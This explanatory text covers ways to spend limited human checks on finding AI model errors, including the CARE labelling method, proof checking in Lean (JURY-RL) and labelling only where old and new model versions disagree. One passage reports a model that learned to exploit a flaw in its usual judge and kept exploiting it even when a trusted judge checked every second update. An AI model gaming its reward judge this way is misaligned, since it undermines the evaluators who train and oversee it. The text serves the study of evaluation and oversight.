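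Checking the answers a model is least sure of finds more errors per check, but it misses the errors the model is confident about. Suppose a model is unsure of 1,000 of its 10,000 answers and gets 40% of those wrong, while it is confident about the other 9,000 and gets 2% of those wrong. A reviewer with 300 checks could expect to find about 120 errors by checking only unsure answers, or about 6 by checking only confident ones. Checking only unsure answers would leave all 180 errors among the confident answers undetected.

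| Where the 300 checks go | Errors found among unsure answers | Errors found among confident answers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure answers only | 120 | 0 |
| Random answers | 12 | 5.4 |
| Half to each group | 60 | 3 |

Checking some outputs the system is unsure of and some it is confident in finds many errors without ignoring those made confidently. Weighting each group's error rate by the group's size still gives an unbiased overall error rate.

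Researchers call confident errors that nobody expects *unknown unknowns*. In 2011, Joshua Attenberg, Panos Ipeirotis and Foster Provost made a game in which they paid people to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, and paid more when the classifier was more confident. People found such errors more efficiently than random checks did. However, these finds don't show how common errors are, because people had gone looking for them.

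If all the dogs in a classifier's training pictures are black, it may confidently label a white dog a cat. In 2017, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed an automatic search for such errors. Their method groups the classifier's confident answers by shared features, has a person check a few from each group, and directs more checks to groups that turn out to contain errors. It works best when errors cluster, because finding one mislabelled white dog then leads to others. But the features must describe what the errors have in common.

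Ramya Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2018) studied agents that learn in a simulator and then act in the real world. If the simulator has no ambulances, an agent may treat an ambulance like any other car. Their method uses a person's demonstrations or corrections to train a second model, which predicts where the agent would act badly. The agent could then ask for help only in those situations. The agent couldn't always perceive the differences between situations, so ones that looked identical to it could receive conflicting corrections. The researchers therefore estimated how likely the agent was to act badly in each kind of situation. They tested the method in simple video games with simulated human feedback.

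### Choosing which training problems to label

Predicting where a model is wrong can also reduce the labelling needed for training. Training on a model's own majority answers often leads to collapse, while labelling every problem is expensive. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore obtain true labels for only 20% of problems. Their method, CARE, sorts the problems in each batch into three groups.

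1. One small classifier predicts whether the majority answer is right. CARE trains on the most reliable majority answers without buying labels.
2. For the remaining problems, another classifier predicts how much a true label would change the training update. CARE buys labels where it expects the biggest change.
3. CARE discards the rest.

A label is most useful when a model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer. When model B calculated 2975 + 1828 eight times, it gave 3191 four times and the correct 4803 twice. On CARE's scale, the true label would change the update by 5.0. The change would be 2.8 for the model that gave 3191 twice and six other wrong answers once each, and 0 for model A, whose majority answer was right.

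The table shows average accuracy on six maths tests for three sizes of Qwen3 model.

| Training | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.9% | 14.7% | 25.4% |
| Majority answers only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
| Plus true labels for a random 20% | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| Plus true labels for the 20% with the most divided answers | 22.5% | 31.5% | 36.9% |
| CARE, with true labels for 20% | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
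| True labels for all problems | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

CARE closed 55% to 88% of the gap between majority answers and full labelling. Labelling random problems, or the problems where the model's answers disagreed most, made little difference.

Choosing the right problems explains only part of this. Wang and colleagues also tested an ideal selection method that used the true answers to find the most valuable labels, but kept the majority answers for all the other problems. It scored 22.8%, 35.0% and 39.5%, worse than CARE at all three sizes. The other selection methods also improved when training used only the labelled problems. Discarding doubtful majority answers therefore seems to matter as much as obtaining labels, because wrong answers left in the training data can undo the labels' benefit.

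A trusted judge may have to intervene far more often if the model has learned to exploit a flaw in the usual one. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, a model that had stopped improving learned slowly when a trusted judge was used for every tenth update. Preventing collapse took a trusted judge for every second update, and even then the model kept exploiting the flaw.

### Checking majority answers with a proof

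A proof checker can replace some of the human labels in mathematics. In *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a model answers each problem eight times, and a program translates the majority answer into a formal statement and tries to prove it in Lean. If it finds a proof, the answers that match the majority earn a reward. Checking only the majority answer means each problem needs one proof attempt instead of up to eight.

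If the program finds no proof, the majority answer may be wrong or may be too hard to prove. The method then slightly penalises that answer and favours the more common of the other answers. The table shows average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming and general skills.

| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority answers | 32.6 | 30.9 | 41.4 |
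| Proof check, no reward without a proof | 33.5 | 30.6 | 43.2 |
| Proof check, full method | 35.4 | 31.9 | 43.9 |
| True answers | 35.6 | 31.5 | 43.9 |

The full method did as well as training on true answers, even though only 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. The errors came mainly from the translation into a formal statement. A language model used as a judge did worse, at 75.9%.

The smaller differences in the table may be chance. Chen and colleagues also tried rewarding the majority answer when there was no proof. Their formula then rewards the majority answer in every case, so this should be the same as ordinary majority voting. Yet it scored 4.4 and 7.3 points lower on the two Qwen models. Unless the set-ups differed otherwise, training the same method twice can produce larger differences than the gain from penalising unproved majorities.

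A proof check also provides less information than a true label. When the majority answer is wrong, a label gives the correct answer, but after a failed proof attempt the model still has to guess among its other answers.

### Paying only for disagreements

Companies often only need to know whether an update has made a model worse. If the old and new versions give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so a label can't change the comparison. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) therefore buys labels only where the versions disagree.

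Suppose the old and new versions of a system answer the same 10,000 questions and differ on 200. Experts mark those 200 and find the new version right on 90, the old one right on 70, and neither right on 40. The new version therefore gets 20 more questions right, an improvement of 0.2 percentage points. The experts don't need to mark the other 9,800, where the versions agree. In practice, they mark only a random sample of the disagreements. If the versions differ on fewer than 1% of questions, the update can't have lowered accuracy by more than 1 percentage point, and a company satisfied with that guarantee doesn't need experts to mark any answers.

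In tests with a tolerance of 1 point, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. Harmless updates with more disagreement needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 for random labelling. The method detected 651 of 660 deliberately harmful updates that lowered accuracy by at least 2 points, with no false alarms. The tests used classification models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The guarantee doesn't extend to chatbot answers whose quality depends on a judge's opinion.

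This comparison can't detect wrong answers that both versions share, however many there are. If both answer 3191 to the boy's sum, the method records no difference and nobody checks the answer key. Small losses can also add up, because ten updates in a row could each lose just under 1 point and still pass. To find shared errors, a company has to label some of the questions on which the versions agree. Labelling about 300 of these at random would give it a 95% chance of finding a shared error that affects 1% of them.
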